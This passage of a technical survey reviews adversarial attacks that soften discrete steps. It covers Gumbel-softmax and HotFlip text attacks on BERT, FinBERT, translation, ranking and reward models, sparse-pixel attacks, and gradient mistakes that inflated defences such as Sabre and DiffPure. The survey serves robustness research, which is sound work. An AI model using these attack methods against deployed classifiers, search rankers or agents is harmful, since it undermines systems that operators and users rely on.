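Li and Shang don't describe the loss that plain PGD used, so it is hard to tell how much of their method's improvement over it comes from softening the choice of centroid. Their method also changes the descriptor directly, by up to 0.1 per number. The numbers in a 4,096-number descriptor of length 1 have a typical size of 0.016, so an attacker can rewrite the descriptor completely within this limit. If those changes were kept during the tests, the results overstate what an attacker can achieve by altering the image.

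Li and Shang also ran the attack on a ground robot and a drone, inserting precomputed changes into the software once per second. The estimated positions became less accurate, but this attacker already had access to the robot's software.

### The earlier attack on image search

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, had already used both losses, with the correct sign, against ordinary image search. Their comparison is also clearer. The basic attack pushes the descriptor as far as possible from its original value and ignores the centroids, while the other two use the softmax over centroids. All three attacks have a budget of 8/255 and run for five rounds. The table gives the mean average precision, which is high when relevant images come first in the results.

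| Images, network and code | No attack | Descriptor only | Peak loss | Distribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet, 16 bits | 81.0% | 27.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, 36 bits | 86.9% | 13.0% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| NUS-WIDE, AlexNet, 16 bits | 65.7% | 47.7% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| NUS-WIDE, VGG16, 36 bits | 73.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 25.7% |

Using the centroids improved the attack in every row, but getting past a hard step can't be the only reason. The basic attack has a gradient too, since it stops at the descriptor, before the hard step. Feng and colleagues also tested a common form of search that quantises only the database images, so no hard step lies between the query and the distances, and the gains were about as large. On the first row's system, the basic attack reduced precision to 25.3% and the distribution loss reduced it to 10.2%. The centroids mark where the database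 images lie, so the softmax probably helps the attacker find the changes to the descriptor that matter for the search.

The attack's success depended little on the exact centroids and much more on the network that computes the descriptor. A change made for AlexNet's 16-bit code reduced the precision of AlexNet's 36-bit code to 17.0%, about the same as a change made for the 36-bit code itself (17.2%). A change made for ResNet18 reduced ResNet18's precision from 87.7% to 9.5%, but reduced VGG16's only from 83.6% to 64.5%.

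### Nearest neighbours: the softened rule against a trained imitation

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input x the label of the closest one, or the most common label among the k closest. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) softened the single-neighbour rule by giving each stored example z a weight proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²) and averaging the labels with those weights.

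*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared attacks on this kind of copy with attacks on a neural network. The attacker didn't know the classifier's training data and learned its answers through queries. Attacks on the softened copy were more effective, as one would expect from its similar structure to the classifier. In a white-box test, a direct attack moved the input straight towards the nearest stored example with a different label. It needed no gradient and did better than the attack on the softened copy. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would move the input away.) The attack on the softened copy took only one step, so PGD might have narrowed the gap.

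Later classifiers look for neighbours among the features inside a neural network. In *AdvKNN*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked them by training a single extra layer to reproduce the share of each class among the 75 nearest neighbours. This helped in most tests. Against a classifier that combines the neighbours from every layer, a multi-step attack on the underlying network left 16.8% accuracy on MNIST digits, and using the extra layer reduced this to 6.0%. But on Fashion-MNIST, with neighbours from one layer, the extra layer made the attack weaker, leaving 7.5% accuracy compared with 5.8% for the attack that ignored the neighbours.

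In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a softened rule with this imitation on the same networks. For each class, they find the five stored examples whose features are closest to those of the original image. A softmax over the classes' average similarities gives each class a weight, and PGD minimises the correct class's weight. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an adversarially trained underlying network.

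| Layers used to find neighbours | Softened rule | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Third block | 35.1% | 58.9% |
| Fourth block | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| Both | 41.0% | 54.1% |

The softened rule also did better in every comparison on a set of larger photographs, by 10 to 24 percentage points when the budget was the same. Wang and colleagues designed this attack and also ran the competing attack, so an independent test would be useful. The advantage did not require a precise temperature, since the attack still beat the imitation when they multiplied the best value by 1,000. The relaxation also did not have to reproduce the rule exactly. It averages similarities within each class, while the real classifier counts labels among the nearest examples overall.

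Softening the system's own rule therefore seems better than training an imitation when the attacker knows the stored patterns and the match scores already vary smoothly with the input. The softened rule contains the stored patterns, whereas a trained imitation has to infer their effect from the system's answers. A badly chosen sharpness can cancel this advantage, as the ARTMAP results show. If the scores are flat too, as in a weightless network, the attacker also has to soften the steps that produce them or search for threshold crossings without a gradient. A trained imitation is most useful for components whose rule the attacker can't read, such as the camera chips.

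## When the attacker's own choice is discrete: which words, which pixels

Most of the attacks described so far change numbers, such as pixel values or the coordinates of a mesh's corners, and the hard steps come later in the pipeline. An attacker on a text system has to replace whole words, because a word can't be changed by 0.01. Similarly, an attacker who may repaint only 100 pixels of a photograph has to either include each pixel or leave it out. In both cases the first hard step is the attacker's own choice, and softening it creates a mismatch at the input.

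### A weighted mixture of words

A text classifier begins by looking up each word in a table, which gives a vector e_v for every word v in its vocabulary. (The table also contains pieces of words, but "word" will do for both.) To soften the lookup, the attacker gives every word in the vocabulary a score at each position, turns the scores into weights p_v with a softmax, and feeds the network the mixture

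ē = Σ_v p_v e_v.

Everything after the lookup is smooth, so the gradient now reaches the scores. As with a soft argmax, raising the score of word v changes the loss at the rate p_v (e_v − ē) · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed vector ē.

The factor p_v makes the choice of sharpness harder than usual, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) built such mixtures for FinBERT, which labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They gave the original word a score of 20 and the other 30,521 words a score of 0. The original word then has 99.994% of the weight, so the input is almost real text, but every other word has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and a correspondingly small slope. For one test they lowered the 20 to 10, which makes the slopes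 about 9,000 times larger but leaves the original word with only 42% of the weight and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary.

### Gumbel-softmax sampling

The attacker eventually needs real words, and one way to get them is to treat the weights as probabilities and draw a word at random. The draw is a hard step too. Gumbel-softmax sampling softens it by adding random noise g_v to each score θ_v before the softmax:

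w_v = exp((θ_v + g_v)/T) / Σ_u exp((θ_u + g_u)/T), with g_v = −log(−log U_v),

where each U_v is a random number between 0 and 1 and T is the temperature. This form of noise has a convenient property: the chance that word v ends up with the highest noisy score is exactly its softmax weight p_v.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words.

| | "good" | "fine" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score θ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
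| Chance of being drawn, p | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Random number U | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise g | −0.19 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| Noisy score | 1.81 | 2.53 | 0.37 |
| Weight w at T = 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Weight w at T = 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.9992 | below 10⁻⁹ |

In this draw, "fine" wins. With T = 0.1 the network receives almost exactly the vector for "fine", and with T = 1 it receives a blend of the candidate words' vectors. Over many draws, "good" wins 57% of the time. The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so the attacker can differentiate the formula with the noise held fixed and average the gradient over several draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).

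### Why the result needs another test

Real text can't contain a mixture of words, so an attack can succeed with mixed vectors and fail with every word in the mixture. This can happen only in a nonlinear network, because in a linear one a mixture never does more damage than the most damaging word in it. Averaging two safe swerves similarly produced a crash in the copy of the driving planner.

The attacker therefore draws real words from the final weights and runs each resulting text through the deployed system. Even if each text has only a 3% chance of fooling the classifier, 100 draws have a 95% chance of producing at least one that does.

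### Making a model write too much

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used Gumbel-softmax to search for inputs that make a translation model produce overlong outputs, which could tie up a commercial service. Such a model writes one word at a time, always taking the highest-scoring word, and stops when that "word" is an end marker. The length of the output is a count, so it has no useful derivative. They replaced it with a loss over the k words of the current output,

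J = Σ_t max( s_t(end) − max_{z ≠ end} s_t(z), −ε ),

where s_t holds the scores at step t. Minimising J pushes the end marker below the best alternative at every step. Once the marker trails by ε, that step contributes nothing more. The formula needs no substitute for the argmax that picks each output word, because the scores respond smoothly to the input until one of the picks changes.

The attacker could replace 30%, 50% or all of the words in a German sentence, at positions chosen at random, and the new words didn't have to make sense. The model's English translations of the 100 original sentences had at most 75 words. When the attacker could replace every word, about 10% of the attacks produced translations of more than 100 words, and in the most extreme case a three-word input produced 575 words. The long outputs mostly ended by repeating a few words over and over.

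Wang and colleagues write that PGD found such outputs 1,000 times more often than random search, but the two rates have different units. Random search made 10,000 attempts on each of 100 sentences, a million in all, and succeeded three times. Those successes could come from three different sentences, compared with about ten for PGD. When only 30% of the words could be changed, random search succeeded 79 times, while PGD did worse than when it could change more of them.

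To find out what held PGD back, they let the attacker replace the word vectors with any vectors. Every attack then produced more than 500 words, and they concluded that the discreteness of text is the bottleneck. Their settings may explain part of PGD's difficulty. The original word started with a score of 1 and the other 36,547 words with −1, which gives the original word a weight of 0.02%. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a score by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 800 steps at their rate of 0.005 can move a score by about 4. Even if the search raised one new word's score by 4 and lowered all the others by 4, that word would end with a weight of about 8%, so most draws would miss it.

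Pixel values are continuous, so attacks on images need no such relaxation. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on two captioning models, with limited success. The first reads strips of one to three handwritten digits. PGD could make it output extra digits, but not with brightness changes of 0.01 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. The second, Show-and-Tell, describes photographs. With changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, only one of 500 photographs led to a caption of more than 20 words, the maximum in the training data.

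They attribute the failure to the model's strong bias towards familiar captions and to saturated gates in the network. A saturated gate has a slope close to zero, so the attack may have failed because it had almost no gradient to follow. To settle such cases, they built a verifier that encodes the whole network, including each argmax, as exact constraints and searches for an input that breaks the length limit. The verifier proved that very small changes can't lengthen the digit reader's output, but it ran out of time on larger ones. They report no proof for Show-and-Tell.

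### Fluent changes to text classifiers

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used the Gumbel technique to train a network that replaces words in texts. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, dropped the separate network and optimised the word scores for each text directly. They also tried to keep the text readable by adding two penalties to the loss:

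- The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model, so it grows when a word is unlikely to follow the ones before it.
- The similarity penalty matches each original word with the closest word in the altered text, using vectors that depend on context, and grows as the matches get worse.

Both penalties accept mixtures, so the whole loss is differentiable. The language model must share the target's vocabulary because both models take the same mixture weights as input. Guo and colleagues therefore had to train a language model specially for BERT, a widely used text network.

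The GBDA attack starts with a score of 12 or 15 for each original word and 0 for every other word. In BERT's vocabulary, that gives the original word 84% or 99% of the weight. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. The transfer version optimises the scores on another network, GPT-2, and tries up to 1,000 texts on BERT. The table compares the accuracy left after GBDA with the accuracy left after BERT-Attack, which needs no gradient.

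| Texts | No attack | GBDA on BERT | GBDA, transfer from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 11.4% |

The transfer attack used only the classifier's labels and needed fewer queries than BERT-Attack on all three datasets. On Yelp, for example, it needed 43 queries per text, compared with 273 for BERT-Attack. The same GPT-2 scores also worked against three other networks, reducing their accuracy to between 7.5% and 17.4% on the news and film texts.

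On Yelp, the transfer attack was more effective than the attack with full access to BERT. But it also used ten times as many samples, and its texts were less similar to the originals, so its advantage may not be a sign of a bad gradient, as it usually would be.

Another mismatch occurs when the classifier splits the text into different pieces from those the attack chose. For example, the attack may choose "jui" and "cy", but the classifier may split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of the pieces, and they measured all accuracies after splitting the text again.

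It is harder to ensure that the old label still applies. A limit of 8/255 per pixel practically guarantees that a photograph still shows the same thing, but no numerical limit does that for text. In one published example, the classifier must judge whether a statement follows from a rule that pesticides should not exceed official limits where these exist. The attack changed a statement that there is "no" assigned limit into one that there is a "varying" limit. The classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new statement. Some of the attack's successes may therefore not be classifier mistakes, and Guo and colleagues didn't have people relabel the examples they show.

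### Testing real words during the search

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured the gap between relaxed and real text. For each news sentence, they used a linear approximation of FinBERT to predict whether a rewording with similar meaning could change the label. They predicted that it could for up to 76% of sentences using word mixtures, and for up to 97% using mixtures of real paraphrases. When they tried the paraphrases themselves, at most 40 per sentence, the label changed for only 39% of sentences.

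The true share probably lies between these figures. The success rate rose from 11% with four paraphrases to 31% with 25 and was still rising, so more paraphrases would have found more failures. But the linear approximation for word mixtures held only up to a distance of about 0.03 from the original sentence, and every paraphrase was at least about 0.25 away.

An older method called HotFlip avoids mixtures by computing the gradient on the real text. It estimates the effect of replacing word o with word v as (e_v − e_o) · ∇L, which is the softmax derivative given above without the tiny factor p_v. The estimate is rough because a replacement is a large step, so the attacker uses it only to propose candidates, then tests each one on the real model.

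Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used HotFlip on the models that search engines use to find and rank passages, and on reward models, which grade answers. In the search-engine tests, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. The attack keeps the 16 best versions of the passage and tests 256 new ones per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 tests in all. They ran it this long because shorter attacks made models look more robust than they were. Training a model against one kind of attack often failed to protect it against others. For example, resistance to word swaps didn't carry over well to an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence or the search query itself.

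*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no gradient from the target. It trains a network to propose replacement words, samples words from the network's softmax, and records how far the target's confidence in the correct label falls. It combines this fall with a score for similarity of meaning, then multiplies the result by the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled words to update the network. The target receives only real words, so its responses are free of the mismatch between relaxed and discrete inputs. However, training takes many queries because each text yields a single number instead of a full gradient.

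On classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to about 2% with at most 20 queries per text, not counting those made in training. The attack also allows visible errors. In one example, it succeeded just by replacing the final full stop with the letter "g". Guo and colleagues' fluency penalty would discourage such a change, so the two attacks solve problems of different difficulty.

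### Choosing exactly K pixels

Ordinary PGD can limit the number of changed pixels in its projection step by keeping the K largest changes and resetting the rest. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that this version tends to get stuck, probably because each round erases the changes to pixels outside the chosen set, so those changes never grow large enough to be kept.

Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a colour change and a separate score that persists between rounds. On the forward pass, the attack changes only the K pixels with the highest scores. On the backward pass, it skips the selection and uses the derivative of a sigmoid of each score. The set of selected pixels still changes only when the order of the scores does. If the set stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new random scores.

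Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, also select the top K on the forward pass, but take the derivative from a smooth version of the whole selection. A pixel with score r_i gets the soft mask value

p_i = F((r_i − b)/t), with b chosen so that Σ p_i = K,

where F is an S-shaped curve and t is the temperature. If G_i is the benefit to the attacker of raising the mask value of pixel i, the derivative for its score is

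f_i (G_i − Ḡ),

where f_i is the slope of the curve at that pixel and Ḡ is the average benefit, weighted by these slopes. Suppose that K = 2, t = 1 and there are four pixels, which puts b at 1.5.

| Pixel | Score | Hard mask | Soft mask | Benefit G | Derivative for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 5 | +0.06 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 4 | −0.14 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 6 | +0.47 |
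| D | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 | −0.39 |

B's score falls and C's rises, so C will soon take B's place. The derivatives sum to zero because the number of places is fixed. Sparse-PGD's sigmoid has no such constraint, and all four scores would rise. The sigmoid is also steepest at a score of zero, wherever the boundary between chosen and unchosen pixels lies, whereas F is steepest at the boundary.

LS-PGA (the attack on thermometer encoding) and both Gumbel-softmax attacks described above feed mixtures to the network during the search. A text attacker could instead feed the drawn words to the network in the forward pass and use the softmax only to compute the derivative. This applies backward-only substitution to the attacker's choice and removes the mismatch in the forward pass.

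### Results with a fixed number of pixels

Antczak and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that both target classifiers had labelled correctly. The table gives success rates. PGD-L₀ is the version that enforces the limit through projection.

| Classifier | Pixels K | Fast LapSum | Sparse-PGD | PGD-L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 10 | 11.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 100 | 78.6% | 47.0% | 20.3% |
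| ConvNeXt | 500 | 100% | 94.6% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 24.5% | 15.5% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 92.6% | 66.3% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 91.8% |

All three attacks had the same pixel limit and at most 500 steps, but Antczak and colleagues tuned the learning rate of their own attack for each classifier on 100 separate images and mention no such tuning for the other two. The attacks also update the colours differently. Putting Sparse-PGD's sigmoid derivative into the new attack, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the gain comes from the smooth top-K.

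It may also be possible to improve the new attack, because its formula gives no gradient to the replacement colours of unchosen pixels. These colours start close to the original ones, so the attack estimates the usefulness of an unchosen pixel from the effect of a very small, partly random change. Zhong and Liu had a similar problem and tried a second gradient that updates the colours of all pixels. They found that this gradient explores more widely, but that the gradient limited to the chosen pixels makes better use of them. They combined attacks that use each gradient.

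During the search, colours can take any value, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour. Antczak and colleagues therefore rounded each finished image to 8-bit colour and counted a success only if the classifier still misclassified it. Rounding changes a colour by at most half a brightness step, which is a much smaller change than replacing a mixture of words with a single word. Fewer than K pixels change if a replacement colour matches the original, but the number can't exceed K.

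The "fast" in the name refers to finding the threshold b, which the attack must do at every step. An earlier version, LapSum, repeatedly summed over all the scores to find b. The new solver uses a small random sample to locate b roughly, sorts only the scores nearby, and checks that b lies among them. For a million scores, this takes 0.9 milliseconds instead of 41. On ten photographs of 2.3 to 3 million pixels, attacks with the two solvers succeeded on the same images, as expected, since both compute the same function. The new solver made the whole attack about twice as fast. Both attacks failed on all ten images with 500 pixels, succeeded on four with 1,000, and succeeded on eight with 2,000, which is less than 0.1% of each image.

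## Image-cleaning defences: when the testers used the wrong gradient

A relaxation introduces some error, so it makes sense only for a step that has no useful derivative. Many defences clean an image with a neural network before classifying it, and that network already has a derivative. People testing these defences often used a substitute for that derivative anyway, sometimes by mistake and sometimes to save memory, which made the defences look much stronger than they were.

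### Sabre: a substitute nobody needed

Sabre, a defence presented at a leading computer security conference in 2024, cleans each image to remove an attacker's pattern, then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that it lowered the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, from 29% to 11%. They also stressed that the cleaning step was fully differentiable. Yet their test code ran the step only in the forward pass and replaced it with the identity in the backward pass, as if it were not differentiable.

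In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) removed the identity by changing one line of code. On MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5% under the original seven-step attack and to 0% with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it also fell to 0%. The original tests had therefore missed nearly all of the failures because they used the wrong gradient, and only the last few because the attack had too few steps.

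Suppose a cleaning step replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss is 3 times the first cleaned pixel minus 2 times the second. An attacker who treats the cleaning step as the identity when computing the gradient raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the average and the loss unchanged. The true derivative of the loss is 0.5 for both pixels, so an attacker who uses it raises both, and the loss goes up.

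Sabre's published results already contained warning signs. Accuracy was about 93% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD.

The designers responded with three new versions of the code. The first added a rounding step with a custom derivative. For a scaled pixel value z, their formula is roughly round(z) − e·z, where e is a small constant. The rounded part has zero slope, so the derivative is −e. PGD uses only the sign of the derivative, so it moved every pixel in the wrong direction, however small e was. This time the identity was the right substitute, and with it Carlini reached 100% success on CIFAR-10, using a model he had trained with the published code. On MNIST, where the code made every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded on only 21% of images, because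 rounding does protect such digits. That was still higher than the 13% an earlier study had found against rounding alone.

The next version rounded to eight levels with no differentiable substitute. The gradient was zero, and accuracy under PGD appeared to be 90%. Carlini left out the rounding during the search, restored it for the final test, and reduced accuracy to 0%. The last version had no rounding, but PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Reversing the direction of every step lowered it to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

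Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, had found a similar case in DISCO, another learned cleaning defence. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 47.2% when the attack used backward-only substitution, but zero when it used the true gradient.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models can generate pictures from noise in the same way as the robot policies described earlier generate movements. In 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean images:

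1. Mix the image x with random noise n, to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, in many small steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 steps and a is about 0.9. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the size of an 8/255 change. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern, and the model, trained only on clean images, should restore the picture without it. Lee and Kim explain that too little noise leaves the pattern in place, while too much destroys the picture. GDMP, a variant, uses the original image to guide the noise removal.

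Every step of this process is smooth, so an attacker doesn't need a relaxation, but the length of the process makes the gradient hard to compute. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every layer, and Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that repeating a deep network for so many steps creates a chain of thousands of layers. The noise also differs each time, so the attacker has to average the gradient over several draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).

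### Four ways back through the loop

Testers have used four methods to get a gradient through the loop:

- The identity on the way back ignores the cleaning altogether. It adds almost no computation, since the gradient goes only through the classifier.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, treats noise removal as a continuous process and solves a second equation that carries the gradient back through it. It recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays low. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
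- The surrogate process of Lee and Kim removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, for instance 10 instead of 100. The attacker uses ordinary backpropagation on this short version, then tests the image on the full one. The short version is a differentiable copy, with some mismatch.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step. On the way back, it reruns one step at a time to recover that step's internal values, applies the chain rule, and then frees the memory. The gradient is exact if the second run repeats the first.

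Suppose a purifier shrinks fine detail by 3% at each of 100 steps and leaves broad areas of light and shade alone. About 5% of any fine detail the attacker adds then survives. In a surrogate with ten steps of 30%, about 3% survives, which is close enough for the attacker to learn that fine detail is a poor use of the budget. If the surrogate is the identity, 100% survives, so the attacker wastes much of the budget on a pattern that the purifier will mostly erase. This can happen even when the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, as it did with the learned copies of camera chips.

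Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured the running time and memory use of checkpointing on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Checkpointing doubled the running time but kept memory use constant, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

Exact gradients are still slow to compute, which helps explain why testers looked for shortcuts. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that one attack step on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 17 seconds with 10 noise samples and 53 seconds with 128, on a data-centre graphics card. At the 10-sample rate, 200 steps take almost an hour per image, and a test on 512 images takes about 20 days.

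### When an exact gradient is not exact

Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. One occurs because a common software library and the code that reruns each step round the time slightly differently. The errors build up, and after DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the difference between the wrong gradient and the right one was as large as the right gradient. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the two were almost at right angles. But an error of that size could also mean that the wrong gradient was close to zero, or that it had the right length and was 60 degrees off. In either case, it could still point PGD in a useful direction. They say only that earlier attacks "likely" used this library.

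Another mistake affected tests of guided purifiers. MimicDiffusion generates its picture from pure noise and uses the input image only to steer the process. The steering uses a gradient, which the attacker must differentiate in turn, and standard software does not do this by default. If that derivative is missing, the attacker gets no meaningful gradient, even though the process has no hard step. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and reduced it to 25.8%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies of each image.

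### How DiffPure's reported accuracy fell

Two other studies, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), attacked DiffPure with checkpointing. *ADBM* also proposes a new purifier. The table gives the accuracy from each test. "Noise samples" is the number of random draws over which the attacker averaged each gradient. A range is the typical number that Kassis and colleagues report for earlier work.

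| Test | Images and budget | Gradient | Noise samples | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adjoint | 10–20 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adjoint | 20 | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Surrogate | 20 | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adjoint, extra loss | 10–20 | 46.9% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Checkpointing | 10–20 | 62.1% |
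| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Checkpointing | 20 | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Checkpointing | 128 | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Identity | 20 | 80.4% |
| Du and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Checkpointing | 20 | 43.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | Adjoint | 10–20 | 40.9% |
| Du and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | Checkpointing | 20 | 24.0% |

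Most of the fall in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 came in 2023, before the tests with checkpointing. Using exact gradients instead of the surrogate made less difference. When Li and colleagues repeated Lee and Kim's attack, accuracy was 51.1%, about five points higher than under Li and colleagues' own attack.

Kang and colleagues' extra loss rewards differences between the images as noise is removed and the images at the same noise level as noise was added. They included it because a gradient that starts at the classifier may fade before it reaches the input. With correct gradients, however, the extra loss seems unnecessary. When Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with a majority vote, attacks with and without the extra loss both left it with 39.5% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, the attack with the extra loss did worse, leaving 42.2% compared with 32.8% without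 it.

One test in the table left accuracy at a surprisingly high 62.1%, even though it used checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues blame faulty gradients. Their own test used more noise samples, which could explain part of the difference. But they also repeated a stricter test from the study that reported 62.1%, in which an attack succeeds if any of 20 cleaned copies of the final image fools the classifier. They reduced accuracy from 56.3% to 30.9% with only 10 noise samples, so the number of samples is unlikely to be the main reason. The choice of attack may matter too. Lee and Kim found that the AutoAttack battery left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, while PGD with averaged gradients left it with 46.8%.

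### Wrong gradient or too little search

High accuracy under attack can come from a bad gradient, too few steps or too few noise samples. A tester can tell these apart by changing one at a time.

When Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method's gradient with the surrogate's in the same kind of attack, accuracy fell by 27.5 points. Du and colleagues lowered it by 37 points by replacing the identity with exact gradients, using 20 noise samples in both cases. These differences come mainly from the gradient.

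Li and colleagues kept the exact gradient and tried a larger search. Their attack with 20 noise samples and 200 steps left accuracy at 45.8%. Doubling the samples left it at 45.6%, and doubling the steps left it at 46.2%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so extending the same search further would probably not have helped.

An attack with a good gradient can still need more steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that clean the screen images an AI agent uses to make decisions, such as pages of a web shop. Its attack differentiates exactly through the noise removal. Continuing the attack to 180 steps, with one restart of another attack, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 points and another's by 2.5. Using eight noise samples instead of two at the end made no difference to the first purifier, so the original attack had stopped too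 early. The test covered only 20 pages, and the 15-point drop has a margin of 2.5 to 30 points.

The same paper checked for bad gradients by raising the budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn the whole page grey. Accuracy with the two purifiers was still 30% and 35% on ten pages. Unless an agent could do as well by guessing, the attack was still missing harmful inputs.

Averaging over noise may also cause problems. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that different noise draws can require conflicting changes to the image, so the mean gradient suits none of them well. Their attack concentrates on the draws that look vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack's code computed gradients for long steps using images from short ones, and that the ordinary attack had the same fault in the original comparison. With both corrected, DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure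 under a majority vote was three images out of 256. On GDMP it did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.4% accuracy where the ordinary attack left 16.8%.

### One cleaned copy or many

A randomised defence may classify the same image correctly one time and wrongly the next. If an altered image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications, a single attempt usually fails, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

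Kassis and colleagues therefore report two measures. For the first, they clean ten copies of the image at every step of the attack and count the attack as successful if any copy fools the classifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.2% by this measure. For the second, the defence takes a majority vote over the cleaned copies, which raised robust accuracy to 39.5% with 10 copies and 47.7% with 128.

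The 17.2% is hard to interpret because Kassis and colleagues compare it with 89.1%, the accuracy on unaltered images cleaned only once. Cleaning an unaltered image ten or more times would also give it more chances to be misclassified, so some of the drop may come from the purifier's randomness rather than the attack. The majority vote avoids this problem because its accuracy on unaltered images rises with the number of copies.

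Testing only once can also make an attack look too strong. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack's code, saved the altered images and cleaned them again. DiffPure's accuracy was 55.5% with one cleaned copy and 61.6% when they averaged over 50, both well above the published 46.9%. They warn that a test that stops at the first successful noise draw counts lucky draws as successes. Under their own attack, accuracy fell slightly, from 45.7% with one copy to 42.8% with 50.

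### What the defenders can still claim

DiffPure kept some of its accuracy under attack, whereas Sabre's fell to zero. In most of the tests with exact gradients by Li, Kassis, Du and their colleagues, DiffPure classified between 35% and 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, either from one cleaned copy or by combining several. The lowest figure comes from a 100-step attack by Kassis and colleagues, tested on a single copy. The highest figures are close to the 47% for plain adversarial training in the 2018 re-examination of defences. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% to 34%, depending on the classifier. When they limited the total change on CIFAR-10 to a Euclidean length of 0.5, a much tighter limit, DiffPure kept 77.7%.

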